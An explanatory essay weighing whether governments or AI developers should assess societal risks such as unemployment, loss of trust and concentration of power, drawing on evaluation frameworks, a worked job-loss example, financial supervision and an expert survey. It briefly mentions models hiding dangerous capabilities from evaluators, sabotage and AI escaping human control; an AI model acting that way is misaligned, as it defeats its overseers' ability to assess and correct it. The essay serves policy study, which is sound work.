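# Who should assess the societal risks of AI: governments or developers?

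## What is a societal-level risk, and what can testing a model say about it?

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The best-known models are general-purpose, meaning the same model can draft a contract, write code and tutor a child. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the organisations that train models and decide on their release. Before releasing a model, developers commonly test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems.

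A societal-level risk is a risk of harm to institutions, markets or the public at large that depends on how a society uses AI, and not only on what one model can do. People fear, for example, mass unemployment, a general loss of trust in news, and a drift of economic and political power towards a few companies. Each of these would result from how millions of people, firms and public bodies use many models at the same time.

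The nearest established term to "societal-level risk" is "systemic risk", which has several meanings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, uses it for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. This meaning is close to "societal-level". In EU AI law, the term means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and in finance it means a risk to the whole financial system.

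### What a model evaluation measures

A model evaluation tests the model itself to find out what it can do or tends to do. It is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models.

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss a typical risk, that an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. One benchmark, HonestCyberEval, gives the model the sections of code where the testers have planted a flaw. It is cheap to run, and a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed against a real target, but a pass is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work. CyberGym covers more, and more varied, flaws from discovery to attack, and appears to cost the most to run. Mougan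 and colleagues consider an evaluation informative if it is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. The evaluator also has to consider how the model could lead to harm, because one output can have many effects and only some of them are harmful.

A break-in involves only an attacker, a model and a target. The path from a model to a societal-level harm is longer, and most of it lies outside the model.

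### Three layers, and misinformation at each

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, who all worked at the AI developer Google DeepMind, propose a three-layer framework for evaluating risk. They draw on safety engineering, which used to check each part of a process separately and add up the results, but found that this method didn't work where software and people interact freely. Whether a capability causes harm depends on context, and each layer of the framework takes more of that context into account.

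The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs and training data. The human interaction layer covers what happens between the system and the people who use it or see its output. The systemic impact layer covers the society, economy or natural environment in which the system is used, and a study at this layer is called a systemic impact evaluation. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their worked example.

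At the capability layer, evaluators mostly measure factuality. They check a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or ask it questions that invite common falsehoods, and count the errors. This doesn't measure whether the errors would mislead anyone. A video of a cat scuba diving is false but fools nobody, and a genuine photograph can be used to support a false claim. Evaluators can also score how realistic an output looks, but critics have found that some automatic scores match human perception poorly. Reference answers also go out of date, as in the Covid-19 pandemic, when agreed knowledge was still forming.

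Testing at the human interaction layer requires human subjects. Researchers ask people to tell synthetic content from human-made content, or measure whether reading an AI-written argument shifts their political views. Several of the experiments that Weidinger and colleagues review found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. Their review also notes that when some items carry a "fake" label, people may trust the unlabelled items more, so a safeguard that works on each labelled item can still mislead readers about the rest. These experiments measure how a particular exposure affects particular people, but not how many others will see such content, how often, or whether fact-checkers and trusted newspapers will reduce its effect.

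Those unknowns belong to the systemic layer. Researchers can track public trust in the media or estimate how much of what people read and watch is false synthetic content. They can also compare places with different access to AI, as one study did with activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Weidinger and colleagues hold that people can foresee harms at this layer earlier but can measure them only once the system is in use, because the effects take time and wide adoption to appear. A small pilot may mislead because large-scale adoption can cancel the effect seen in the pilot, and a study done after wide adoption comes too late to guide the model's design. The cause is also hard to isolate. Researchers could not trace a fall in trust to a particular model, because it would be the joint product of many developers' models, the platforms that carry the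 content and the people who post it.

### Harm without a fault

A model can therefore pass every capability test and still contribute to a societal harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, explain how this can happen even when a system works as intended and nobody misuses it. They note that people tend to sort AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses a system unethically. Both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain, the faulty system or the bad actor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective, which considers how a technology can change people's surroundings and incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people make harmful choices.

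Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped to bring on a war that many of them saw as defensive. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but on this account the danger did not come from malfunction or misuse. Possible counterparts in AI include the displacement of workers, if replacing labour with capital becomes ever more attractive, and monopoly, if AI favours companies that are already large. A risk is structural when changing one agent's behaviour would leave the danger roughly the same. A model evaluation examines one possible trigger of such a danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so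 steep than which event set it off.

Some apparent accidents also have structural causes. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

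Critics have pointed out that these categories are hard to separate. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries and overlap with the other two. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter placed negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people do assign blame for accidents with products, as they did to Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The label therefore matters for assigning responsibility. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI,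 defines structural risks as the broader impact of AI on society and its institutions, and gives joblessness, military conflict and threats to political institutions as examples. It still counts work on these risks as part of companies' responsible development.

A sound model can also cause social harm when it is used at scale. Weidinger and colleagues note that an effect can be too small to detect in any one user and still matter across a population. Bengio and colleagues observe that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread through all of them. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect knock-on effects when many people's assistants interact. A test of a single assistant cannot reproduce these effects.

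Model tests are also often unreliable, which is a separate problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) showed that changing the test format can shift measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores hardly changed. They call the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". Better tests could narrow this gap, but testing a model would still not measure a labour market.

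### Properties of a system, effects on people

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) sorts social impacts into two categories, while Weidinger and colleagues use three. The first category covers seven things that an evaluator can examine in a base system, meaning a system without a fixed application: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. The second covers effects on people and society, in five groups: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider ecosystem and environment.

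*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses bias to illustrate the difference between evaluating a base system and evaluating its effects on society. Measuring skewed associations in a model's training data or outputs is part of evaluating the base system, while linking that skew to systematic discrimination in society requires knowing where and how people use the model. The researchers limited their own review of published evaluations to the seven base-system categories because, in their view, these are within a developer's control and evaluators can often assess them without knowing the application.

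"Social impact" is a wider term than "societal-level risk". A developer can publish a careful social impact evaluation that includes figures for bias, privacy and energy use but omits employment and public trust.

### Five risks in order of distance from the model

Weapons uplift is the extra help that a model gives to someone trying to make, say, a biological weapon. Of the five risks considered here, it depends most directly on the model, because one person with one model may be enough to start the harm. Tests of a model's knowledge and laboratory advice are directly relevant to this risk, and they have already changed decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Even for this risk, the tests give an incomplete picture, because it is hard to establish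 how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds people back.

Manipulation is harder to assess by testing a model, because a developer can measure persuasive power only with human subjects. Bengio and colleagues find that, in experiments, AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing. Early in 2026, they described its real-world use for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread. Laboratory results cannot show who will use persuasive text, on which platform they will publish it, or what competing messages readers will see.

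Benchmarks built from real work tasks give some indication of which occupations AI will affect, according to Bengio and colleagues, but may not predict what happens to employment or wages. A firm whose staff produce more with AI may sell more and hire, or it may hold output steady and cut jobs. Automating the expert tasks in a job tends to open it to more people at lower pay, while automating the simple tasks tends to raise pay and reduce the number of posts. Evidence from before December 2025 was mixed, in a pattern that benchmark scores could hardly have predicted. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no discernible link between AI and total employment. Other research found that after the release of ChatGPT demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%, and that employment of younger Americans in exposed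 jobs declined.

Loss of trust in information is even further removed from what testing a model can show. A test can show how realistic a model's images are, or whether its watermark, a hidden signal that marks content as synthetic, survives cropping. But part of the harm requires no false output, because once people know that convincing fakes exist, a wrongdoer can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Weidinger and colleagues include this possibility in their case study. A wrongdoer could still use that excuse even if a developer blocked every deceptive request to its own model.

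Of the societal risks, concentration of power is the furthest from what a model test can measure. Solaiman and colleagues trace it to the small number of countries and companies that can build advanced systems and to the high cost of training them. For tracking surveillance and military use, they suggest little beyond counting the devices sold or the systems deployed, and secrecy makes even that difficult. A test could show whether a model agrees to help with mass surveillance, which is one route to concentrated power. For market power, a good test result points to a greater risk, if anything, because a more capable and reliable model attracts more customers and makes them more dependent on its maker.

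This ordering is rough, and the border between model and society is gradual. Solaiman and colleagues themselves classify tests of whether a model helps with weapons under "concentration of authority", which they list as an effect on society. Some measurements of a model are also early signs of wider effects. Weidinger and colleagues mention energy use, which can indicate environmental impact, and unequal performance across user groups, which may predict unequal effects on those groups.

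Researchers are trying to extend such links. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) connects benchmark results to the risk categories in EU guidance, but says that these connections are not definitive and that experts may disagree about them. Other researchers study systems in conditions closer to everyday use. The method in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) follows a panel of people as they use a system repeatedly and records how effects build up. This can capture changes in the panel's habits, but the panel does not represent a whole economy. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework with similar aims, says that current evaluations largely miss society-wide shifts.

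### The actors and their three tasks

Four kinds of organisation recur in the debate. Developers train the models. Application builders, often the same companies, turn them into products, such as a tutoring service or a tool for hospitals. Third-party evaluators include universities, auditors and non-profit groups. A developer's test of its own model is called first-party evaluation, and a test by anyone else is called third-party evaluation. Government bodies include regulators, statistical offices and AI security institutes. The institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced models and study their risks.

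Governments and developers each have a remit, the risks they have the authority to address or have committed to address. Many developers set out part of theirs in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a test result is concerning. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

Dealing with a risk involves three tasks: assessing it, judging it and addressing it. Assessing a risk means producing evidence about it. Judging it means deciding whether it is acceptable, which measurement alone cannot settle. Weidinger and colleagues note that the same rate of factual error may be tolerable in a tool for creative writing and intolerable in a news service. They argue that such thresholds are legitimate only if they come from suitable institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic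 bodies and fair public deliberation. Addressing a risk means acting on it, for example by delaying a release or retraining workers. An organisation may be equipped for one task but not another. A developer can hold back a model but cannot extend unemployment insurance, and a statistical office can count lost jobs but has no mandate to decide what level of job loss is acceptable.

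## Why might governments be better placed than developers to assess these risks?

The case for having governments assess the societal risks of AI rests on several claims. Governments can see what is happening across firms, hold public data, know particular sectors, and can follow effects for many years. They are responsible for public safety, and how much risk to accept is a political judgement. Developers gain from favourable findings about their own products. Only governments can act on society as a whole. Some of these claims are about who should produce the evidence, while others are about who should judge it or act on it. Someone could accept most of them and still doubt that governments should do the assessing.

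Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation according to the three layers of their framework. They give developers the primary responsibility for evaluating capabilities, because developers know most about what they are building and have most control over it. They consider application builders best placed to study how people interact with a product. They assign systemic impact to third parties, including governments, civic groups, organisations that represent users, and private bodies. These parties may have specialist knowledge of finance, public health or the environment, and regulators may have access to public data. Studies of systemic impact also tend to take a long time, which suits public bodies with a duty to consider long-term public safety.

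Weidinger and colleagues add that all these actors usually have some responsibility at every layer, so the division is not strict. Application builders, who are often also the developers, may hold private records of how customers use a product, which puts them in a key position to study systemic impact too. Governments are only one kind of third party on the list, and the only reason given that applies specifically to them is their duty to protect the public. The researchers also all worked for a developer, and their scheme leaves the slowest and least certain studies mainly to outsiders. The scheme may still be right, but it needs support from other arguments.

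### Four developers and one occupation

An example with invented numbers illustrates the most distinctive argument for assessing risks across firms. Suppose there are 100,000 insurance claims clerks, and four equal developers sell models that can do part of their work. With all four models on the market, employers need only 96,000 clerks, so the joint effect is a loss of 4,000 jobs, or 4%. The models are close substitutes, so if one disappeared, 95% of its use would move to a rival.

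One developer's economists now estimate how many jobs their own model has eliminated. They use the normal method for measuring an effect, comparing the world as it is with one in which their company never released the model. Employers that use this model account for 1,000 of the 4,000 lost jobs, but rivals' models would have replaced 950 of those 1,000 clerks without it. The developer's own effect is therefore 50 jobs, or 0.05% of the occupation. The other three developers do the same calculation and get the same answer. All four are correct, but their findings add up to 200 jobs, so none of their assessments includes the other 3,800.

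Building up the same market one developer at a time shows where those jobs went.

| Developers on the market | Total jobs lost | Jobs lost because of the latest arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| 2 | 3,900 | 100 |
| 3 | 3,950 | 50 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 50 |

Whichever model arrives first causes nearly all of the job losses. Once all four are on the market, removing any one of them restores only 50 jobs. Each developer therefore measures a loss of 50 jobs from adding its own model to the other three, although the four models together eliminate 4,000 clerks' jobs.

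A developer could report a share of the joint loss instead. One method economists use to calculate shares, the Shapley value, averages what each participant adds over every possible order of arrival. Here it gives (3,800 + 100 + 50 + 50) ÷ 4, or 1,000 jobs for each developer, and the four shares add up to the total loss of 4,000. But to calculate its share, a developer has to know the total, which depends on its rivals' products and on employment across the whole occupation.

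By the same arithmetic, a company that withdrew its model to protect the clerks would save only 50 jobs and lose all its sales in this market. The job losses are a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because changing one company's behaviour would barely reduce them.

The example depends heavily on the models being close substitutes. If one developer had a model that no rival could match, withdrawing it would bring back many of the lost jobs, and a study by that developer could detect a large effect. So a company with a long lead can learn more about its own impact than a company whose rivals have similar models.

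A government also could not read the 4% directly from employment figures. A statistical office might find that the number of clerks had fallen by 6%, but two percentage points of that fall would have happened anyway because people were buying less insurance. To separate the causes, analysts would compare clerks with workers in similar occupations that use less AI, and they would want to know which employers adopted the models and when. The developers hold some of that information. A university or an industry association could also add up the effects if all four developers shared their data. Only a government, however, can pass a law that makes every developer take part.

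### Bank by bank, or the whole system

Financial supervisors have dealt with a similar problem. They check whether each bank could survive its own losses (microprudential supervision) and whether the banks together could endanger the financial system (macroprudential supervision).

A simplified example shows how banks can each obey a safety rule and together make a crisis worse. A bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5, capital being the owners' money that absorbs losses, and a rule requires capital of at least 5% of assets. The assets then lose 1 in value, which leaves assets of 99 and capital of 4, about 4%. To get back to 5%, the bank sells assets worth 19 and repays debt with the money, which leaves assets of 80 and capital of 4. A supervisor who looked only at this bank would approve. But if many banks hold the same kind of asset and all sell at once, they push the price down, which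 causes new losses and forces new sales.

Forced sales of this kind helped spread losses in the financial crisis of 2008. Governments afterwards set up bodies to watch the whole financial system, including the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States, the European Systemic Risk Board, and the Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England. They also continued to supervise individual banks. For its stress tests, the Bank of England chooses one scenario, such as a deep recession, and the commercial banks estimate their own losses under it. The Bank then checks the estimates and considers what they mean for the system.

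Under a similar arrangement for the claims clerks, a public body would set common definitions, collect figures from all four developers on how insurers use their models, and combine these figures with employment records. The developers would still do much of the measuring. The comparison with finance therefore supports putting a public body in charge of the combined data, which is a more modest proposal than having governments do all the assessing.

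The comparison with banking has weaknesses. Banks have been legally required for decades to report in money, using standard accounts. Trust in the news has no comparable unit, and developers have no common system for recording how people use their models. Financial supervisors also find it hard to watch the whole system even with good data, and few of them anticipated the 2008 crisis.

In the *Washington University Law Review* in 2024, the legal scholar Noam Kolt draws on financial regulation, public health and climate policy to plan for what Kolt calls algorithmic black swans, large societal harms from AI that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt attributes them to the interaction of technology, organisations and regulation rather than to a single product. Since nobody can forecast such harms reliably, Kolt recommends that regulators use a range of unrelated strategies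 and keep testing new ones. On this view, a public body that tracked only employment in occupations exposed to AI might miss other kinds of harm.

### What governments would monitor

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, made an early and detailed proposal for public monitoring. Jess Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, so this proposal too came partly from inside a developer. They observed that governments used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI mainly by calling experts together when a problem arose, which was slow and unsystematic. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats a measurement to show change over time.

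The main worked example is facial recognition. In 2018, the Gender Shades project found that several companies' systems performed unequally for people of different genders and skin types, and IBM changed its system in response. A year later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested more than a hundred systems from many companies and found significant differences between demographic groups. Gender Shades had itself built on a dataset and method that NIST developed earlier. NIST's work thus showed how systems performed across the whole market and also made independent research easier.

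This example, however, concerns a property of products rather than an effect on society. Whittlestone and Clark also suggest tracking things closer to societal-level risk, such as how much each sector spends on AI, which economically important tasks people use it for, and recorded cases of harm. They would also track what share of the talent, data and computing power each actor controls, which bears directly on concentration of power and which no developer could compile alone. They acknowledge that measures and datasets will not be enough to assess all of AI's societal impacts, and that researchers must also study how AI systems interact with social forces.

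Under their proposal, governments would examine only what any customer could buy, without asking for privileged access to companies' internal technology. That would be enough to compare four models, but not to find out which employers use them or for what. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, goes further. It calls for laws requiring developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and for protection of employees who blow the whistle. Without such rules, according to the paper, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Even this minimum list leaves out how people use models at work, which is the information a study of the clerks would most need. Governments could therefore gain a view across firms by legislating, but they do not have one automatically.

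### Data, expertise and time

The claim about public data is easier to defend, because tax, benefit and health records cover people who have never used a particular company's product, and a study of lost jobs or damaged health needs data on those people. Whittlestone and Clark point out that the private institutes that compare countries' AI industries lack governments' access to national data. Some security monitoring also depends on classified information.

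Developers have a different advantage, because they know what their next model can do before anyone outside does. An employment ministry may understand the work of claims clerks very well without knowing that a much better model will arrive in three months. Whittlestone and Clark thought that governments could partly make up for this by following published research, benchmark results and how much computing power and data developers use. Weidinger and colleagues mention studying the economic impact of comparable technologies as another way to start early. A ministry would still learn more from access to the unreleased model than from either method. Ideally, a forecast of effects on employment would combine the developer's knowledge of the model with the ministry's knowledge of the work.

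Whittlestone and Clark give practical reasons for doing much of this work inside government. Staff who work closely with policymakers are more likely to measure what policymakers need. They also build technical skills that other departments can draw on, and the government can reuse their tools for new purposes without depending on contractors. In their proposal, universities and companies would still have plenty to do under contract, provided that the government sets the aims and keeps the core data and tools.

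Public bodies are better placed than companies to keep measuring AI progress over time, for reasons that have little to do with skill. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a yearly competition in which robots picked items and stowed them on shelves, which gave outsiders a regular measure of progress in a field that is hard to evaluate. Amazon then ended it, and Whittlestone and Clark understand that this was because progress had been slower than the company hoped. A company has no obligation to continue measurements it no longer finds useful. A legal mandate gives a public body's measurements more protection, though a new government can cancel or redirect them.

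Some harms only become visible over long periods. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of social media and eating disorders in teenagers, a link that people suspected long before they had evidence for it. They also describe Collingridge's dilemma, which is that evaluating a technology early can do more to shape it, but evaluating it later is more accurate. The dilemma is worse for a developer than for a government. Late evidence about lost jobs is of little use for designing a model that is already on sale, but a government can still use it to change taxes, training or unemployment benefits.

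### Public safety and acceptable risk

Wasil (2023) writes in *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI* that governments, not big technology companies, should manage catastrophic risks. Wasil, a researcher in AI policy, was criticising responsible scaling policies, an early form of frontier safety framework. Wasil argues that society would not let the heads of technology companies run nuclear facilities or laboratories for dangerous viruses on their own terms, and that leading AI developers themselves believed their technology might cause a catastrophe.

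The comparison with nuclear power supports government oversight more than government assessment. Private companies run nuclear power stations in the United States and produce much of the safety analysis themselves, under federal licences and inspection. Wasil is also writing about models that could enable biological attacks or escape human control, and a developer's own tests are at least relevant to those dangers. The article does not discuss unemployment or trust in information. The government's duty to protect the public from such harms would not by itself show who can measure them best, but it does make the government responsible for measuring them if nobody else does.

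A stronger argument for governments is that someone has to judge which risks are acceptable. Whether a loss of 4% of clerks' jobs is acceptable depends on whether the clerks find other work at similar pay, who benefits from cheaper insurance, and how much weight each of these deserves. Economists can inform that decision, but expertise doesn't give them or a developer's board the right to make it for everyone else. Kolt's proposal that regulators should give greater weight to worst-case outcomes when they compare costs and benefits is also a judgement about acceptable risk, since people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the proposal.

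Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluators also make value judgements during the assessment, when they choose which harm to study and how to measure it. If insurers kept all their clerks but halved their hours, a study that counted jobs would find no harm, while a study of wages would find a great deal. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to document such choices, and want the important ones to be made through inclusive public processes. That is a good reason to give the public a say in what gets measured, but it doesn't settle whether civil servants should do the measuring.

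### Who gains from a favourable finding

According to Kolt, two things discourage developers from dealing with large societal harms. Competition pushes them to build the most capable system, and they are unlikely to bear the social cost of what they build. A fault that annoys customers reduces a company's sales, so the company has a reason to look for it. The claims clerks in the example are not the customers, and their losses do not appear in any developer's accounts.

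Whittlestone and Clark warned that if governments did not help to set the standards for assessing AI, industry would capture them and "mark their own work". They also predicted that, without public monitoring, companies would probably fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. Weidinger and colleagues, writing from inside an AI developer, also call for a real separation between the people who build systems and the people who vouch for the systems' safety through evaluations. One technical reason they give is that when developers can see a test, they start to improve the model's score on it, which makes the score a weaker measure of safety.

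Wasil adds that if a company needs two years to learn how to control its system and believes a rival is two months behind, competition will tempt it to carry on regardless of what its tests show. Wasil notes that Anthropic's policy and the framework behind it allowed companies to break their commitments in such a situation.

A conflict of interest can distort the assessment of societal risks even when nobody is dishonest. The developer in the example can honestly publish its figure of 50 jobs, and an auditor would find no mistake in the calculation. The bias comes from the choice of question, because a developer that prefers the smaller number only has to ask its economists about its own product. A motive to mislead does not prove that companies have done so. That would take evidence of how they have reported on their effects.

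Developers' conflict of interest is a reason for someone independent of them to assess these risks, but a university or a charity might also be independent. Governments also have interests of their own. Whittlestone and Clark list promoting commercially valuable AI and comparing national strength among the uses of public monitoring. A ministry that wants its country to lead in AI may not welcome a study showing that AI has harmed the country's workers.

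### Acting on the results

A developer cannot retrain clerks employed by other companies or rewrite competition law. If four rival developers agreed to restrict sales, even with a good motive, the agreement could itself break competition law. Governments can impose the same rule on all four. Wasil prefers a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train a model or an agency that licenses advanced systems, and both need that authority.

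Governments' power to act on AI risks is a strong reason for them to receive the evidence, but a weaker reason for them to produce it. Whittlestone and Clark favour a close link between producing evidence and acting on it, because officials often receive information that does not fit the decision they face. However, many countries keep their statistical office separate from the ministries that use its figures, so that a minister whose policy is failing cannot change them.

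### Should developers have to prove safety?

The most serious opposing view starts from the principle that whoever creates a risk should have to show it is under control. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an online essay about tests of AI models, objects to a system in which independent evaluators look for danger and, if they find none, everyone assumes the model is safe. The evaluators may fail to detect a dangerous capability, especially if a model has learned to hide it. They will also tend to have less money, less expertise and less access to the newest models than the developers. And if the worst outcome is the permanent loss of human control, wrongly approving a model is far worse than delaying one.

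The essay proposes a system modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before selling a new drug, a company must research it extensively, report the risks it finds and get the government's approval. AI developers would likewise have to produce evidence that a model was safe, which a government or government-approved body would review. The essay estimates at most a 50% chance that such a system will be adopted and work well, but argues that it is worth pursuing.

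Giving developers the work of assessment conflicts only slightly with the case for government when it comes to weapons uplift and other risks that depend mainly on one model. The developer produces the evidence, and the government judges it and decides whether the model may go on sale. Wasil, who wants governments to manage catastrophic risks, supports a licensing agency that would work this way. Supporters of the two positions disagree about who should run the tests, but agree that developers should not have the final word.

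Societal risks are harder to fit into the scheme. In a drug trial, researchers give one group of patients the drug and another a placebo or an existing treatment, then compare the two. Nobody can give a new model to one society and withhold it from an otherwise identical one. Evaluators can study likely systemic effects before release, for instance from the record of comparable technologies, but such studies produce forecasts, not proof. Strictly requiring proof before release would therefore either block every model or become a formality. And in the invented market for claims clerks, each of the four developers could prove that its own model had almost no effect, so all four would receive approval and 4,000 jobs would still be lost.

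Medicine has the same gap. The maker of an antibiotic can show that it is safe and effective for the patient who takes it. But resistant bacteria spread because of the total use of antibiotics from many manufacturers, in hospitals and on farms. Even after drugs are approved, public health agencies still need to track resistance by collecting results from many laboratories.

The principle behind the burden of proof still applies here in a different form. Governments could require developers that profit from a technology to supply usage data in a common format, help pay for public studies, or accept conditions that tighten if early signs of harm appear. Developers would then carry part of the burden without having to prove something that no single company can know. However the tasks are divided, people will still disagree about what should happen while the evidence is missing. Supporters of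 the burden of proof would hold a product back until somebody had shown it to be safe, while a government that relies on monitoring would let it spread and watch for damage. Some damage, such as a lasting concentration of power, may be hard to undo once it appears in the data.

### How experts divide responsibility

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked specialists who should address the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants considered 24 risks from an existing catalogue, ranging from privacy to environmental harm.

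For each risk, the experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They gave developers of general-purpose AI median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and gave "governance actors", a group that includes governments, regulators and standards bodies, the same ratings for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 to 3, although the experts considered them and the users of AI the most vulnerable. The study therefore provides no evidence that experts want to shift responsibility for societal risks from developers to the state.

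Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on a model cannot resolve unemployment or power centralisation, the study's term for concentration of power. They say these risks come from the structure of markets and the distribution of gains rather than from the model itself, which makes them matters for competition policy and labour protection more than for developers' safety teams. The study's written results include no separate pattern of responsibility for either risk, though they do show that agreement on developers' responsibility was especially common for system safety and malicious use. MIT's *Delphi findings* presents the ratings for individual risks as an interactive chart.

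The experts sometimes disagreed widely in their comments. One wrote that chatbot makers should not have to protect call centre workers, just as solar panel makers are not responsible for miners who lose their jobs. This expert gave the duty to the call centres that adopt the chatbots. Such adopters are easy to overlook in a debate about governments and developers. On power centralisation, another expert doubted that practical safety measures would help much, because they are not aimed at competition and antitrust cases move slowly. A third rated governance actors as only minimally responsible for addressing fraud, reasoning that a judge is not responsible for crimes and that a regulator's job is to make others deal with the risk. Others thought that governments had more responsibility than companies, because governments are ultimately responsible for protecting the public.

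The ratings are hard to apply to assessment because the experts were judging who should address each risk, and a body that should act on unemployment need not be the one that measures it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, defines responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. A developer could therefore score 5 because it helps to cause a harm, and a government could score 5 because it has a duty to respond. Governance actors also include standards bodies, which can be private, so a high rating for this group does not always mean that the experts favoured governments.

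The panel has limits too. Participants chose the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, and 66 claimed expertise in inequality and employment, compared with 80 in power centralisation. Of those who gave an employer, only 12 worked for a government and nine for a leading AI company, and 79% of the full sample came from Europe or North America. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. Saeri and colleagues add that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data would not settle.

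The study's estimates of harm need similar care. The experts gave unemployment with inequality and power centralisation each an 11% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even with practical, cost-effective precautions. A financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic, as were more than a million deaths. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning 100,000 dollars a year would reach that financial loss if they were out of work for one year, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

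Saeri and colleagues also see a danger in the shared responsibility that their experts favoured, because each actor may leave a risk to the others. Developers that fear falling behind rivals may press governments for looser rules, which would weaken both of the groups that the experts trusted most with these risks.

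## Which societal risks do developers treat as theirs to assess?

Frontier safety frameworks are the clearest record of which risks developers treat as theirs to assess. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, and AI that speeds up AI research. None has a threshold for unemployment, loss of trust in information or market power. OpenAI removed manipulation from its framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added it to its own five months later.

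By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and EU law, lists manipulation again. When it published this policy in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Policy | Risks covered | Test for inclusion | Where other concerns go |
|---|---|---|---|
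| Anthropic, July 2026 version | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | The most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence | Rules for customers; research on societal impacts |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Five criteria, including severe harm that is immediate or beyond remedy | For persuasion: rules on model behaviour and political use; investigations of misuse |
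| Google DeepMind, April 2026 version | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misaligned AI | A foreseeable path from a model's capabilities to severe harm | Google's other safety practices and AI Principles |
| OpenAI, policy on legal duties, May 2026 | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | The Preparedness Framework, for practices that go beyond the law |

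### How OpenAI's criteria exclude slow harms

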